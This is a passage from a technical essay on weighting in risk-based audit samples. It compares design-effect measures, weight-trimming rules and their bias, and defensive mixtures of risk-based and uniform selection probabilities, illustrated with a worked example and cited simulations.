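Henry and Valliant found the same pattern when they drew 10,000 samples at each of three sample sizes from an artificial population based on US tax returns of exempt organisations. Kish's measure and the shortened formulas all overstated the design effect by a wide margin. Calibration reduced the mean squared error of estimated total liabilities by a factor of about 1.2, but that of estimated total expenses by a factor of 35 to 50. Kish's measure could not reflect this difference because it depends only on the weights, which were the same for both estimates.

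Valliant, Dever and Kreuter's *deff* documents an R function that computes the Kish, Spencer and Henry design effects. For an audit of yes-or-no errors, dividing N by the average weight of the errors is simpler and needs no regression line. But finding that average requires knowing how many errors are in the low band.

Estimating the effective sample size from the errors found does not solve this problem. The natural estimate is N times the sum of their weights, divided by the sum of their squared weights. With typical finds in the other two bands, the 98% of audits that miss every low-band error give an estimate near 10,800, and those that find one give about 23. No ordinary audit gives an estimate near the correct value of 69. Li and colleagues could measure effective sample sizes reliably because they repeated each experiment 500 times on already labeled data.

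### Checks on individual weights

A common check is the largest weight's share of the total weight, which is 4.5% in the example. This share can understate how much a single error affects the estimate, because only the weights of errors enter it. If an audit finds one low-band error and the expected number of errors elsewhere, the low-band error makes up 96% of the estimate.

The average weight of the errors cannot exceed the largest weight, so the variance-based effective sample size cannot fall below N divided by the largest weight. This lower limit is 22 for the risk-only design and about 1,560 for the square-root rule. It holds wherever the errors are, so it is the only figure here that requires no assumption about the low band. It can be too pessimistic, because the effective sample size is that small only if every error has the largest weight.

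The auditor can also compute how far one error found in each band would move the estimated rate, by dividing the band's weight by N. The change is 4.5 pp in the low band, 0.019 pp in the medium band and 0.0007 pp in the high band, so a manager who has never heard of a design effect can see that one error in the low band would overturn the result. The check does not show how likely such an error is to be found, so the auditor should report the expected number of errors found in each band alongside it. If the auditor squares each band's change, multiplies it by that expected number and adds up the three products, the total is very nearly the variance of the estimate. Henry suggests a related check for samples already drawn, based on Cook's distance, which analysts use to find single observations that strongly influence a regression.

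A third check comes from importance sampling, a method for estimating averages under one probability distribution from draws made under another. Its users fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest of the n weights, by convention the top 3√n (134 when n is 2,000). The fitted shape parameter, k, indicates how heavy the tail is. The fitted tail has a finite variance when k is below 0.5, and users treat the estimate as unreliable when k is above roughly 0.7.

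This Pareto diagnostic was designed for situations where later draws may produce larger weights than any seen so far. An auditor sets every inclusion probability and so knows the largest possible weight in advance. In the example, the top 134 weights take only two values, 45,000 and 187.5, so a smooth curve fitted to them means little. The fit makes more sense with a continuous score, and it can alert an analyst who has only the sampled weights. When applied to the weights alone, however, the diagnostic doesn't account for the errors, and neither does Kish's formula.

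### Planning and reporting

The variance-based size, computed under several assumptions about the number of errors in the low band, is the right measure for planning. With the risk-only design, it falls from 10,800 if the band has no errors to about 3,290 if it has 9, 470 if it has 90, and 69 if it has 900. With 20 low-band reviews, the auditor can hardly tell these cases apart, and so should choose a design that remains acceptable in the worst case anyone considers plausible. If nobody can agree on a worst case, the auditor can use the lower limit set by the largest weight. The planned Kish size is also worth computing if the same reviews will serve other questions, especially ones unrelated to risk.

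A report on a finished audit should give the number of decisions, reviews and errors found in each band, the band's weight, and how much one more error there would change the estimate. If the report includes the Kish size, it should calculate it from the planned probabilities and label it as a summary of the weights. If it includes a variance-based size, it should state the assumption behind it, for example "69 if one low-band decision in 1,000 is wrong, 10,800 if none is". A report that gave only 10,800 because the reviewers found no low-band errors would present the organisation's belief about that band as a result of the audit.

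## Trimming large weights and the bias it brings

Once the audit has drawn its sample, the auditor can no longer change the inclusion probabilities but can still limit the weights. Weight trimming replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. This lowers the variance but biases the estimator, so the standard deviation alone no longer describes its accuracy. Statisticians instead use the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Its square root, the root mean squared error, is in the same units as the estimate and equals the standard deviation when the estimator is unbiased.

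To trim the weights, the auditor chooses a cap, lowers any weight above it to the cap, and either drops the excess weight or moves it to other reviews.

### Dropping the excess

Suppose the auditor drops the excess. An error with a weight w above the cap c enters the sample with probability 1/w and then adds c to the sum. On average it contributes c/w, whereas it would contribute 1 without trimming. Each trimmed error therefore loses the fraction 1 − c/w, and:

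Bias = −(1/N) × Σ yᵢ × (1 − c/wᵢ)

where the sum runs over the decisions with weights above c. The bias is never positive, so trimming without redistribution can only push the estimated error rate down.

In the worked example, a cap of 2,500 cuts the weight of each low-band error by 94.4%, from 45,000 to 2,500, so the band's 900 errors count as 50 on average. The expected estimate is then 0.195% instead of 0.28%, a bias of −0.085 pp. But the low band's contribution to the variance falls from 40.5 million to about 125,000, and the estimate's standard deviation falls from 0.638 to 0.055 pp. The root mean squared error is 0.101 pp, which is less than a sixth of the untrimmed estimate's and also lower than the 0.118 pp of a uniform sample.

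An auditor who reviewed nothing in the low band and recorded it as clean would do slightly better still, with a root mean squared error of 0.099 pp. The cap that minimizes the mean squared error is L/(1 + L/w), where L is the number of errors in the low band. Here that cap is 882, and it lowers the root mean squared error only to 0.098 pp. At that cap the 900 errors count as 18. So the trimmed estimate is accurate almost entirely because it ignores a band that happens to contain few errors.

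Trimming also changes nothing in the 98% of audits that find no low-band error. In the other 2%, the only audits with direct evidence against the organisation's belief about the band, it typically lowers the estimate from about 4.7% to about 0.44%.

### If the low band is worse than believed

The same cap performs very differently depending on how many low-band decisions are wrong.

| Low-band decisions that are wrong | True error rate | Average trimmed estimate | Root mean squared error, trimmed | The same, untrimmed |
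|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.042 pp | 0.042 pp |
| 0.1% | 0.28% | 0.195% | 0.101 pp | 0.638 pp |
| 1% | 1.09% | 0.24% | 0.858 pp | 2.01 pp |
| 10% | 9.19% | 0.69% | 8.51 pp | 6.36 pp |

If 1% of the low band were wrong, the true rate would be almost four times as high as in the original example, but the average trimmed estimate would rise only from 0.195% to 0.24%. An organisation reading that figure would have no reason to doubt its belief.

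Trimming still gives a lower mean squared error in that case, because the untrimmed estimate varies so much. Trimming reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds as long as the band contains fewer than about w(w + c)/(w − c) errors. That threshold is about 50,300 errors here, or 5.6% of the band, at which the audit would expect to find about 1.1 errors in the low band.

Bias matters more than variance when an audit runs every year, although this comparison treats them as equally bad, because averaging several audits reduces the variance but not the bias. If 1% of the low band is wrong, the average of six untrimmed audits is already more accurate than the average of six trimmed ones. If 0.1% is wrong, it takes 56 audits, which is too many to be useful for an annual audit.

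Trimming looks best when the belief under audit is nearly true, but it hides the error when that belief is false. A low mean squared error in a planning calculation therefore mostly reflects the error rate assumed for the band.

### Moving the excess to other reviews

After trimming, the weights in the example add up to only about 150,000, although there are 1,000,000 decisions. Survey statisticians often restore the total because users expect the weights to add up to the population size. According to Chen, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates*, the usual method is to multiply all the weights below the cap by a constant that restores the original total.

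In a risk-weighted audit, this badly distorts the estimate. With the expected numbers of reviews, the low band's capped weights add up to 50,000 and the other weights to 100,000, so the auditor has to multiply the other weights by 9.5 to reach 1,000,000. The 1,500 high-band reviews then represent 95,000 decisions, although the high band has only 10,000, and the medium band's reviews represent another 855,000. The expected estimate becomes 1.81%, more than six times the true rate, because high-risk and medium-risk decisions now represent low-risk ones.

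The Hájek estimator has a similar effect without a separate redistribution step. It divides the trimmed sum by the total of the trimmed weights, which gives an estimate of about 1.3%. An auditor whose software rescales weights automatically could therefore redistribute the excess weight without noticing.

Some statistical agencies cut the weight of an influential unit to one and spread the excess weight over the other units. Chen and colleagues warn that this tends to cause large biases, and say that a weight between one and the original usually works better.

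Returning the excess to the band it came from instead would undo the trimming, because all low-band reviews have the same weight and this would restore the original 45,000.

Survey statisticians avoid the problem by not counting a weight as an outlier if the design made it large on purpose. Van de Kerckhove, Mohadjer and Krenzke (2014), in *A Weight Trimming Approach to Achieve a Comparable Increase to Bias across Countries*, explain that when a survey deliberately samples some groups more heavily than others, statisticians trim within each group separately. By that standard, none of the weights in the worked example would be trimmed.

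### How surveys choose a cap

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, uses trimming for its normal purpose. *Trimming of School Base Weights*, a page the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) last updated in 2008, describes the rule for schools. If a school's weight is more than three times its "ideal" weight, the rule cuts it to that limit. The ideal weight is the one the school would have received if the survey had sampled it from the right list at the right rate.

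These weights were in a sense mistakes, since a large new school might have entered through a district with a low probability of selection, or a private school might have been much bigger than its record suggested. The rule affected 16 of 131 eligible new schools and 17 of 59 eligible private schools whose affiliation had been unknown. In the audit, by contrast, 45,000 is the weight the design specified, so a rule based on the ideal weight would leave it unchanged unless the auditor first conceded that the design was wrong.

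Most other rules compute the cap from the weights. The table shows the results of applying these rules to the worked example, using the expected numbers of reviews and dropping any weight above the cap.

| Rule | Formula for the cap | Cap in the example | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the median | k × median (k = 3) | 20 | 0.110% |
| Multiple of the mean | k × mean (k = 3) | 1,500 | 0.193% |
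| Median adjusted for variation | 3.5 × √(1 + CV²) × median | 210 | 0.190% |
| Interquartile rule | median + k × interquartile range (k = 4) | 6.67 or 730 | 0.103% or 0.191% |
| Contribution to entropy | √(k × Σw²/n) (k = 10) | 14,200 | 0.218% |
| Assumed weight distribution | the weight that 1% of weights would exceed | 3,300 | 0.197% |

The median is a poor starting point here because about three quarters of the reviews are in the high band, where the weight is 6.67. Three times that is 20, so the rule also trims the medium band and loses most of that band's errors. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues helped to design the adjusted version for an international survey of adult skills. The factor √(1 + CV²) is the square root of Kish's design effect from weighting, so the cap rises where weights vary more. The adjustment was meant to avoid trimming many weights in one country and few in another,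 which would have made the bias hard to compare. Even so, the survey's consortium did not apply the rule to three of the 15 countries it weighted, because their weights varied so much.

The interquartile range is the difference between the weight a quarter of the way up the sorted list and the weight three quarters of the way up, called the third quartile. Capping weights at the median plus four interquartile ranges was the most stable rule in Potter and Zheng's simulation with census tracts, where the cap was about 206 in every sample, however large the biggest weight was. The rule would be less stable in the audit, because the weights take only three values and the third quartile falls right at the boundary between the high and medium bands. If slightly more than three quarters of a sample's reviews are in the high band, the range is zero and the cap is 6.67. If slightly fewer are, the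 cap is about 730. Roughly half of all samples would get each cap.

The contribution-to-entropy rule trims any weight whose square is more than k times the average squared weight. An early NAEP report set k to 10. Statisticians usually repeat the procedure, moving the excess to the untrimmed weights each time, until no weight exceeds the limit. In the example, repetition lowers the cap from 14,200 to about 2,890, but the redistribution raises the expected estimate to 1.80%.

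The weight-distribution rule, due to Frank Potter, assumes that the quantity 1/(n × w) follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. With w̄ for the mean of the weights and s² for their variance, its two parameters are:

α = 2 + w̄(nw̄ − 1)/(ns²)

β = (nw̄ − 1) × [1 + w̄(nw̄ − 1)/(ns²)]

The statistician trims the weights to the level that only 1% of them would exceed under this curve, then refits the curve and repeats, up to about ten times. As with the Pareto diagnostic, fitting a smooth curve is not very informative when an audit has only three distinct weights.

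The caps in the table range from under 7 to over 14,000, yet every average estimate is well below the true 0.28%. None of the formulas includes the errors, so none can balance bias against variance.

Van de Kerckhove and colleagues found that trimming did little harm or good in their own survey. They weighted the data for 11 countries without trimming and again under three trimming rules. The estimated bias was below 0.1 points on numeracy scores of about 250, and standard errors changed by less than 5%. But their trimming affected few weights and reduced them moderately. In Austria, for example, the interquartile rule cut the largest weight by almost a third, whereas a cap of 2,500 divides the audit's largest weight by 18.

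### Choosing the cap from the results

Potter also proposed, in 1988, to choose the cap that gives the smallest estimated mean squared error. Write T for the untrimmed estimate of the total number of errors and T(c) for the estimate with cap c. As Chen and colleagues give it, the formula is:

Estimated mean squared error = (T(c) − T)² − estimated variance of T + 2 × estimated covariance of T and T(c)

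The squared gap alone is misleading because it contains sampling noise as well as bias. On average, it equals the squared bias plus the variances of the two estimates minus twice their covariance. The other two terms cancel everything except the squared bias and the variance of T(c), which sum to the mean squared error of the trimmed estimate.

In the worked example, however, the formula has little to work with. If the audit finds no low-band error, T(c) equals T for every cap above 187.5, so the formula cannot tell those caps apart. If it finds one, the terms involving that error come to approximately:

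(45,000 − c)² − 45,000² + 2 × 45,000 × c = c²

The estimated mean squared error therefore grows with the cap, so the rule picks 187.5, the lowest cap that leaves the medium band untrimmed. The estimate drops from about 4.7% to about 0.21%, and the one low-band error found has almost no effect on it. The rule picks a higher cap only if there is a second low-band error, and that cap is 22,500, half the original weight.

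A rule that almost completely discounts the first error found in the low band is unsuitable for testing whether that band has errors. Discounting a single error is still statistically defensible, because one error is weak evidence.

Chen and colleagues also describe a method by Beaumont, Haziza and Ruiz-Gazen that doesn't require choosing a cap. It subtracts half of the largest influence in the sample from the estimated total. Under independent selection, a sampled error's influence is its weight minus one. An audit that finds one low-band error would report about 2.4% instead of 4.7%. In the example, the root mean squared error falls to about 0.33 pp, with a bias of −0.054 pp. If the low band is nearly clean, this method is less accurate on average than a cap of 2,500, but it leaves a higher estimate as a warning when an audit finds a low-band error.

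### Simulations of trimming

Chen and colleagues compared ten estimators in 23 simulated settings. Each population had 20,000 units, from which they drew samples of 200 with probabilities proportional to a size variable. The outcomes were continuous, and their relationship to size ranged from none to a steep curve. Some populations contained outliers. One of the ten was a Hájek estimator with trimmed weights. It reduced weights above three times the mean to that level, rescaled all the weights to preserve the total, and repeated both steps until the weights stopped changing.

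The trimmed estimator did well when the outcome was unrelated to size, and in one setting with outliers where the Hájek estimator's assumptions otherwise held. It did worse in the other settings. Trimming reduces the influence of units with small inclusion probabilities and increases that of units with large ones, so if the outcome is associated with size, the bias grows with the share of weights trimmed. Errors in a risk-weighted audit are associated with the inclusion probability in this way if the risk score works. Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of trimming they tested is seldom an effective way to handle outliers when estimating a mean.

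They also drew a sample of 200 schools from 7,171 in Texas to estimate the average number of pupils receiving free lunches. The true figure was 325. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate was 321, and the trimmed Hájek estimate was 375, with a 95% confidence interval from 338 to 412 that missed the truth. The untrimmed Hájek estimate was already 372, so trimming added only about 3 pupils to the error in this sample.

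Potter and Zheng found similar results when they tested four trimming procedures on five variables. Trimming lowered the mean squared error for the three variables that were only weakly correlated with the weights. It could raise the error when the correlation was stronger, and they advise checking any trimming rule against historical data when such correlations are likely.

A more favourable result comes from Zong, Zhu and Zou (2019), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling*. Their estimator replaces every inclusion probability below a threshold by the threshold, which amounts to capping the weights and dropping the excess. The replacement happens only in the formula, after the draw. (Raising the probabilities before sampling is a separate remedy, even though the IRS study by Henderson and colleagues calls one such setting "trim".)

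To illustrate the gain, Zong and colleagues generated a population of 3,000 values with an average of roughly 0.8. A third of the units had an inclusion probability of 0.2, a third 0.08 and a third 0.001. They raised the smallest probabilities to 0.08 in the formula and repeated the sampling 2,000 times. The variance fell from 0.1187 to 0.0029, but the squared bias rose from nearly zero to 0.0723. The mean squared error fell by only 37%, to 0.0751, and bias made up 96% of it. The new estimate was on average about a third too low, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the bias as small.

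The bias was modest in a second set of simulations, where the values depended on an auxiliary variable to varying degrees. When the sample contained 8% of the population, the mean squared error fell by 44% to 61%, and the squared bias made up at most about a tenth of the error that remained.

Zong and colleagues also prove that, under independent selection, their estimator never has a larger mean squared error than Horvitz–Thompson if the threshold, which is the Kth smallest inclusion probability in the population, is at most 1/(K + 1). They present their first simulation, which breaks this condition, only as an illustration.

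Under this condition, the audit expects less than one review in total among the K decisions whose probabilities the formula may raise. Even if all of those decisions were errors, the bias would be small enough for trimming to improve the estimate. In the worked example, the audit expects 20 reviews in the low band, far too many for the whole band to meet the condition. The rule selects K = 44,999 and a threshold of 1/45,000, which is already the low band's probability, so trimming changes nothing. Any cap that does change the estimate here lacks the guarantee that covers every possible error rate, and depends instead on an assumption about the low band.

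### Weight smoothing and model averaging

A cap lowers large weights abruptly and leaves the rest unchanged. Weight smoothing uses a statistical model to adjust weights more gradually. Chen and colleagues review two versions of this method.

In the first, due to Jean-François Beaumont, the statistician predicts each sampled unit's weight from its outcome and uses the prediction in place of the weight. This removes variation in the weights that is unrelated to the outcome, which can help in a survey with many continuous variables. For a single yes-or-no outcome, the natural prediction for an error's weight is the average weight of all the errors found. Replacing each error's weight with that average leaves the sum unchanged, so the result is again the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. A cruder model that ignores the outcome gives every review the same weight, so the result is again the unweighted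 7.7%.

The second version models the outcomes. It treats the bands' error rates as related and pulls each band's observed rate towards the rate in the whole sample, most strongly where there are few reviews. In the simplest form, the estimate for a band with n reviews gives weight n/(n + σ²/τ²) to the band's own rate and the remaining weight to the whole-sample rate, where σ² is the variance of outcomes within bands and τ² is the variance between the bands' rates. With the example's variances, the low band's own rate of 0.1% gets a weight of about 46%, and the sample's rate of 7.7% gets the rest. The overall estimate is then about 4%, fourteen times the true rate.

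Elliott and Little, who studied such models in 2000, called this oversmoothing. They found that the simplest models gained most when outcomes were weakly related to inclusion probabilities and were vulnerable when the relation was strong. A model that let the average outcome follow a smooth curve across the groups was much more robust. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the method that performed best overall also used a flexible curve, which related the outcome to the inclusion probability. An auditor could fit one too, but its estimates in the low band would depend on 20 reviews and the pattern it fits to riskier decisions.

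Model averaging does not require choosing a single cap. Elliott's version considers every way of merging neighbouring groups, estimates the rate under each, and averages the results according to how probable each pattern is given the data. Merging two groups gives their reviews equal weights, much as a cap does. Three bands allow four patterns, one of which merges the medium and low bands and gives an expected estimate of 1.05%. The data can hardly rule this pattern out, since the low band's 20 reviews would usually contain no error even if its error rate were 1%, the same as the medium band's. The method works well when the groups are similar, but the groups in a risk-weighted audit exist because somebody expects them to differ.

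### Fixing the cap before the results

Suppose an auditor finds one low-band error and the usual number elsewhere. The estimate is about 4.7% with a cap of 45,000 and about 0.21% with a cap of 187.5. The auditor can get any figure in between by changing the cap, and can justify each cap with a respectable formula or precedent. The auditor has a motive to look for a low cap only after finding a low-band error, because otherwise the result seems normal and the cap makes no difference.

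The bias formula is valid only if the cap does not depend on the outcomes. If the auditor sets the cap after seeing the estimate, the bias and variance of the procedure are unknown, because nobody can say which cap the auditor would have chosen with another sample. To choose the cap from data, an auditor can use an earlier audit, or write down a rule such as Potter's in advance and follow it whatever cap it gives.

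Fixing the cap early is easy because the auditor knows every decision's weight before the first review. The auditor should calculate the cap from the planned inclusion probabilities, since even rules that ignore outcomes can give a cap that depends on which decisions happen to be sampled. In Potter and Zheng's simulation, the contribution-to-entropy rule produced its highest cap, 1,312, in the sample that contained the largest weight, so the cap was loosest in the sample that most needed trimming.

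The audit plan should state the cap and what happens to the excess weight. It can also state the bias for any assumed error rate in the low band. With a cap of 2,500, each additional wrong decision per 1,000 in that band makes the bias 0.085 percentage points more negative. The audit report should give the estimates with and without the cap, for example "0.44% with weights capped at 2,500, 4.7% without a cap", and the number of errors the cap affected.

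## Mixing risk-based and uniform selection probabilities

To get more low-band reviews, the auditor has to raise the low band's inclusion probabilities before drawing the sample, because capping the weights adds no reviews. A defensive mixture raises them by assigning part of the review budget according to risk and spreading the rest evenly over all decisions. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommended such mixtures for computer simulations, where concentrating the draws on rare events can leave a few draws elsewhere with very large weights.

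### The formula and its bounds

Write λ for the uniform share, the fraction of the budget that the audit spreads evenly. The inclusion probability of decision i is then:

πᵢ = (1 − λ) × (risk-based πᵢ) + λ × n/N

The risk-based and uniform probabilities each sum to n, so the mixture needs the same expected number of reviews as either design alone. Setting λ to 0 gives the risk-only design, and setting it to 1 gives uniform sampling.

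Since the first term cannot be negative, πᵢ is at least λn/N, and no weight can exceed N/(λn). With 1,000,000 decisions, 2,000 reviews and a uniform share of 20%, the limit is 2,500, five times the weight in a uniform sample. This limit holds however wrong the score is, because even a decision with a risk-based probability of zero has a 1 in 2,500 chance of review.

The limit on the weights also limits the variance. Under independent selection each error contributes its weight minus one, so:

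Variance of the mixture ≤ (1/N²) × Σ yᵢ × (N/(λn) − 1)

Variance of uniform sampling = (1/N²) × Σ yᵢ × (N/n − 1)

The ratio of the first to the second is (N/(λn) − 1)/(N/n − 1), which is very close to 1/λ when the audit reviews only a small share of the decisions. In the example the ratio is 5.008, so the worst possible score can make the variance about five times that of a uniform sample. Under the risk-only design, the variance is already 29 times that of a uniform sample and could be larger.

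A similar argument limits how much mixing can increase the variance when the score is good. Each πᵢ is also at least 1 − λ times the risk-based probability, so the variance is at most about 1/(1 − λ) times that of the risk-based design, or 1.25 times in the example.

Hesterberg proves the 1/λ bound for estimators whose weights are normalised to add up to one, as in the Hájek estimator. The variance of such an estimator, like that of a uniform sample of fixed size, depends on (yᵢ − R)², where R is the true error rate. The Horvitz–Thompson variance depends on yᵢ² instead. For a yes-or-no outcome, yᵢ² averages R and (yᵢ − R)² averages R(1 − R), so the bound for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − R). With an error rate of 0.28%, this adds only 0.28% to the bound.

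Even with mixing, the auditor still needs to code the rare outcome as 1. If correct decisions were coded as 1 instead, the factor would be 357 and the bound would be nearly useless. Under the mixture, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the share of correct decisions has a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.118 percentage points for a uniform sample of fixed size.

### A uniform share of 20% in the worked example

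| Band | Reviews from the risk-based part | Reviews from the uniform part | All reviews | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,200 | 4 | 1,204 | 8.3 |
| Medium | 384 | 36 | 420 | 214 |
| Low | 16 | 360 | 376 | 2,394 |

The low band now gets 376 reviews instead of 20, and its weight falls from 45,000 to 2,394. The standard deviation of the estimated error rate falls from 0.638 to 0.153 percentage points (pp). If the low band has no errors, the standard deviation rises only from 0.042 to 0.045 pp. The planned Kish effective sample size rises from 25 to 460, and the variance-based effective sample size rises from 69 to about 1,190.

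One low-band error now moves the estimate by 0.24 pp instead of 4.5 pp. About 69% of audits still find no error in the low band, because only one decision in a thousand there is wrong. But if 1% of the band's decisions were wrong, only about 2% of audits would find no error there, compared with 82% under the risk-only design.

At the original error rates, uniform sampling is still more precise than the mixture, with a standard deviation of 0.118 pp. The mixture is more precise if the low band contains fewer than about 395 errors, or one in 2,300 decisions, compared with a threshold of 17 errors for the risk-only design. An organisation using the mixture can therefore underestimate the errors in its low band by much more before its audit becomes less precise than uniform sampling, but it finds fewer errors than with the risk-only design.

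The limit of 2,500 is the same as the cap in the weight trimming example, so the two remedies are easy to compare. The table shows the root mean squared error of each estimate.

| Low-band decisions that are wrong | Risk-only | Risk-only, weights capped at 2,500 | Mixture with λ = 0.2 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.042 pp | 0.042 pp | 0.045 pp | 0.097 pp |
| 0.1% | 0.638 pp | 0.101 pp | 0.153 pp | 0.118 pp |
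| 1% | 2.01 pp | 0.858 pp | 0.466 pp | 0.233 pp |
| 10% | 6.36 pp | 8.51 pp | 1.47 pp | 0.677 pp |

If 0.1% of low-band decisions are wrong, a single audit with capped weights is more accurate than one with the mixture, because largely ignoring the band adds little error at that rate. The mixture is more accurate once about 0.29% of low-band decisions are wrong. Averaging repeated audits also improves the mixture more, because its estimates are unbiased. Even at 0.1%, the average of three mixture audits is more accurate than the average of three audits with capped weights.

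### Hesterberg's experiment

Hesterberg tested the idea on a standard normal variable, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rare event was a value above 2.326, which has a probability of 1%. His concentrated design drew values from a bell curve centred on 2.326, so about half exceeded the threshold. The mixtures drew 10% or 50% of the values from the original curve instead. He ran 2,000 experiments of 40 draws each for every design.

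The table gives the mean squared errors with weights like those of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The errors for the two probabilities are in squared percentage points.

| Quantity estimated | Plain sampling | Concentrated design | 10% mixture | 50% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a value above 2.326 | 2.475 | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Average value | 0.025 | 16.4 | 0.096 | 0.031 |
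| Probability of a value up to 2.326 | 2.475 | 44,800 | 579 | 59.4 |

The 10% mixture cut the mean squared error of the average from 16.4 to 0.096 and raised that of the targeted probability only from 0.068 to 0.075. The error of the average was still almost four times as large as under plain sampling, but well within the tenfold limit for λ = 0.1. The last row exceeds the limit because it concerns a common event and the weights are not normalised. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduced the error of 579 to 0.24.

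The figure of 16.4 is too low. Hesterberg calculates that the concentrated design multiplies the variance for the average by 1,433, which implies a mean squared error of about 36. Much of the error comes from very rare draws with huge weights, and even 2,000 repetitions contained too few of them. An auditor who simulates a risk-only design could underestimate its variance in the same way, so it is better to calculate the variance from the formula.

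He developed the method for an electricity company that had to decide how much oil to stock for the winter. The probability of a shortage was about 0.3%, close to the error rate in the worked example. His simpler design took half of its draws from the original distribution and estimated the shortage probability about 12 times as efficiently as plain sampling. For the other outputs, such as the cost of holding the oil, the best normalised estimates were at least about as efficient as plain sampling. Without the mixture, they would have been about 20 times less efficient.

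Hesterberg also warns that the weights in a simulation may look normal even when the design neglects a region, because the simulation may include no draws from that region. The mixture prevents this problem without anyone having to detect it.

### One estimate from all the reviews

An auditor with 400 uniform reviews might estimate the error rate from those alone and use the other 1,600 only to find errors. That estimate is simple and unbiased, but its standard deviation is 0.265 pp. Weighting all 2,000 reviews by their combined probability reduces it to 0.153 pp, a precision that would take about 1,190 reviews to reach with uniform reviews alone. If the low band contains no errors, the gap is wider, with 0.218 pp from the uniform reviews alone and 0.045 pp from all 2,000.

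The gain comes mostly from the high and medium bands. If the estimate uses only the uniform part, each error counts for 2,500 decisions, even in the high band, where the audit has reviewed another 1,200 decisions. All three bands then contribute similar amounts to the variance. Using the combined probability cuts the high band's contribution by more than 99% and the medium band's by 91%. The low band's contribution falls by only 4%, because nearly all its reviews come from the uniform part.

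For this to work, a decision's weight must not depend on which part of the design selected it. If the auditor instead estimated the error rate separately from each part and averaged the two estimates in proportion to their numbers of reviews, a low-band error would count for 45,000 if it came from the risk-based part and 500 if it came from the uniform part. The average is unbiased, but its standard deviation is 0.573 percentage points, which makes it less precise than an estimate from the uniform reviews alone.

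Elvira, Martino and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this result in *Generalized Multiple Importance Sampling*. They compare several valid ways to weight draws from any set of distributions. Weighting each draw by the whole mixture never gives a higher variance than weighting it by the distribution that produced it. Fixing the number of draws from each distribution, instead of leaving it to chance, also never increases the variance. Mukerjee and Elvira (2022) call weighting by the whole mixture the balance heuristic.

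The auditor could also average the two estimates in proportion to their precision. With the best proportions, 88% for the uniform part and 12% for the risk-based part, the standard deviation is 0.248 pp. But finding those proportions requires knowing both variances, and the risk-based part usually contains no low-band error, so it looks far more precise than it is. If it contains none and the uniform part contains one error, proportions based on the estimated variances would give the risk-based part about 97% of the weight. Using the combined probability doesn't require estimating the variances.

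### Records and separate samples

To compute the combined weight, the auditor needs each reviewed decision's chance of selection under both parts of the design. A decision selected through the uniform part therefore also needs a risk score, and it has to be the score the risk-based part used, since a retrained model could give a different one. The simplest approach is to calculate πᵢ for every decision before sampling, store it and make a single draw.

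Sometimes two teams draw their samples separately, perhaps because a risk-based programme already exists. *Survey Methodology* published the formulas for this case in *On combining independent probability samples* (2019). If a decision has probability π₁ in one sample and π₂ in the other, and the samples are independent, its chance of being in at least one of them is:

π = π₁ + π₂ − π₁π₂

The last term corrects for decisions that both samples select. The auditor counts each of these decisions once, so identifiers must match across the two samples. The number of distinct decisions reviewed varies from draw to draw, even if each sample has a fixed size.

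In the example, separate samples of 1,600 and 400 would share only 0.64 decisions on average, so the correction makes little difference. It matters more when probabilities are high. If a decision has a 0.9 chance of selection in one sample and a 0.3 chance in the other, adding them gives 1.2, but the correct probability is 0.93.

The formula also covers a risk-based programme that always reviews the highest scores. Those decisions have a selection probability of one and the rest keep their uniform chance, so the combined estimate is unbiased but not very precise. Suppose the programme reviews the top 1,600 scores and a uniform sample adds 400 reviews. Even if the top 1,600 included every error in the high band, the standard deviation would be 0.212 pp, because each of the other 1,800 errors would have a weight of 2,500. Random selection throughout the high and medium bands gives 0.153 pp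 with the same number of reviews.

If nobody recorded the risk-based probabilities, the auditor can still use the uniform part alone and accept a standard deviation of 0.265 pp.

### Fixing the number of reviews

Under independent selection, the mixture's total number of reviews varies with a standard deviation of about 43. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers may want exactly 2,000. With only three bands, the auditor can draw exactly 1,204, 420 and 376 decisions at random from them and keep the same weights. Fixing the total is harder with a continuous score, because each decision has its own selection probability.

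Conditional Poisson sampling, the fixed-size variant that Skalnes and Oberst recommend, handles this case. In its simplest form, the auditor selects each decision independently and discards the whole sample unless it contains exactly 2,000 decisions. In the example, about one sample in 108 would be kept.

Discarding samples slightly changes each decision's chance of selection. To end up with the intended probabilities, the auditor has to start from slightly different ones, and an algorithm published in 1994 can find them. Each round of it takes a number of steps proportional to n × N, which is two billion here. (The discrepancy it corrects is below 0.01% in the example, so an auditor could reasonably skip it.)

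Skalnes and Oberst also derive how much variance the fixed size removes in large samples. For the estimated error rate, the reduction is:

[(1/N) × Σ yᵢ(1 − πᵢ)]² / Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)

In the example, this is about 0.2% of the variance, or 0.9% if the low band has no errors. Fixing the sample size therefore helps with planning but hardly changes the precision of an estimated error rate when errors are rare. It would matter more for a common outcome, because each extra review would then usually add to the sum.

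Fixing the sample size does not protect against a bad score. In one experiment, Skalnes and Oberst estimated Donald Trump's approval rating in a survey using a predictor they had deliberately distorted, which put average approval at 65% when the true figure was 30%. Fixed-size sampling guided by this predictor had a root mean squared error 86% higher than that of uniform sampling. They advise using uniform sampling, or a different predictor to set the probabilities, when the bias is that large. But an auditor may not know in advance how bad a score is, and a defensive mixture limits the resulting error either way. It also meets their theory's assumption that every inclusion probability stays above a fixed positive limit.

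Some fixed-size methods make the variance hard to estimate because the usual formulas use joint inclusion probabilities, the chance that two given decisions both enter the sample. With independent selection, that chance is the product of the two separate probabilities.

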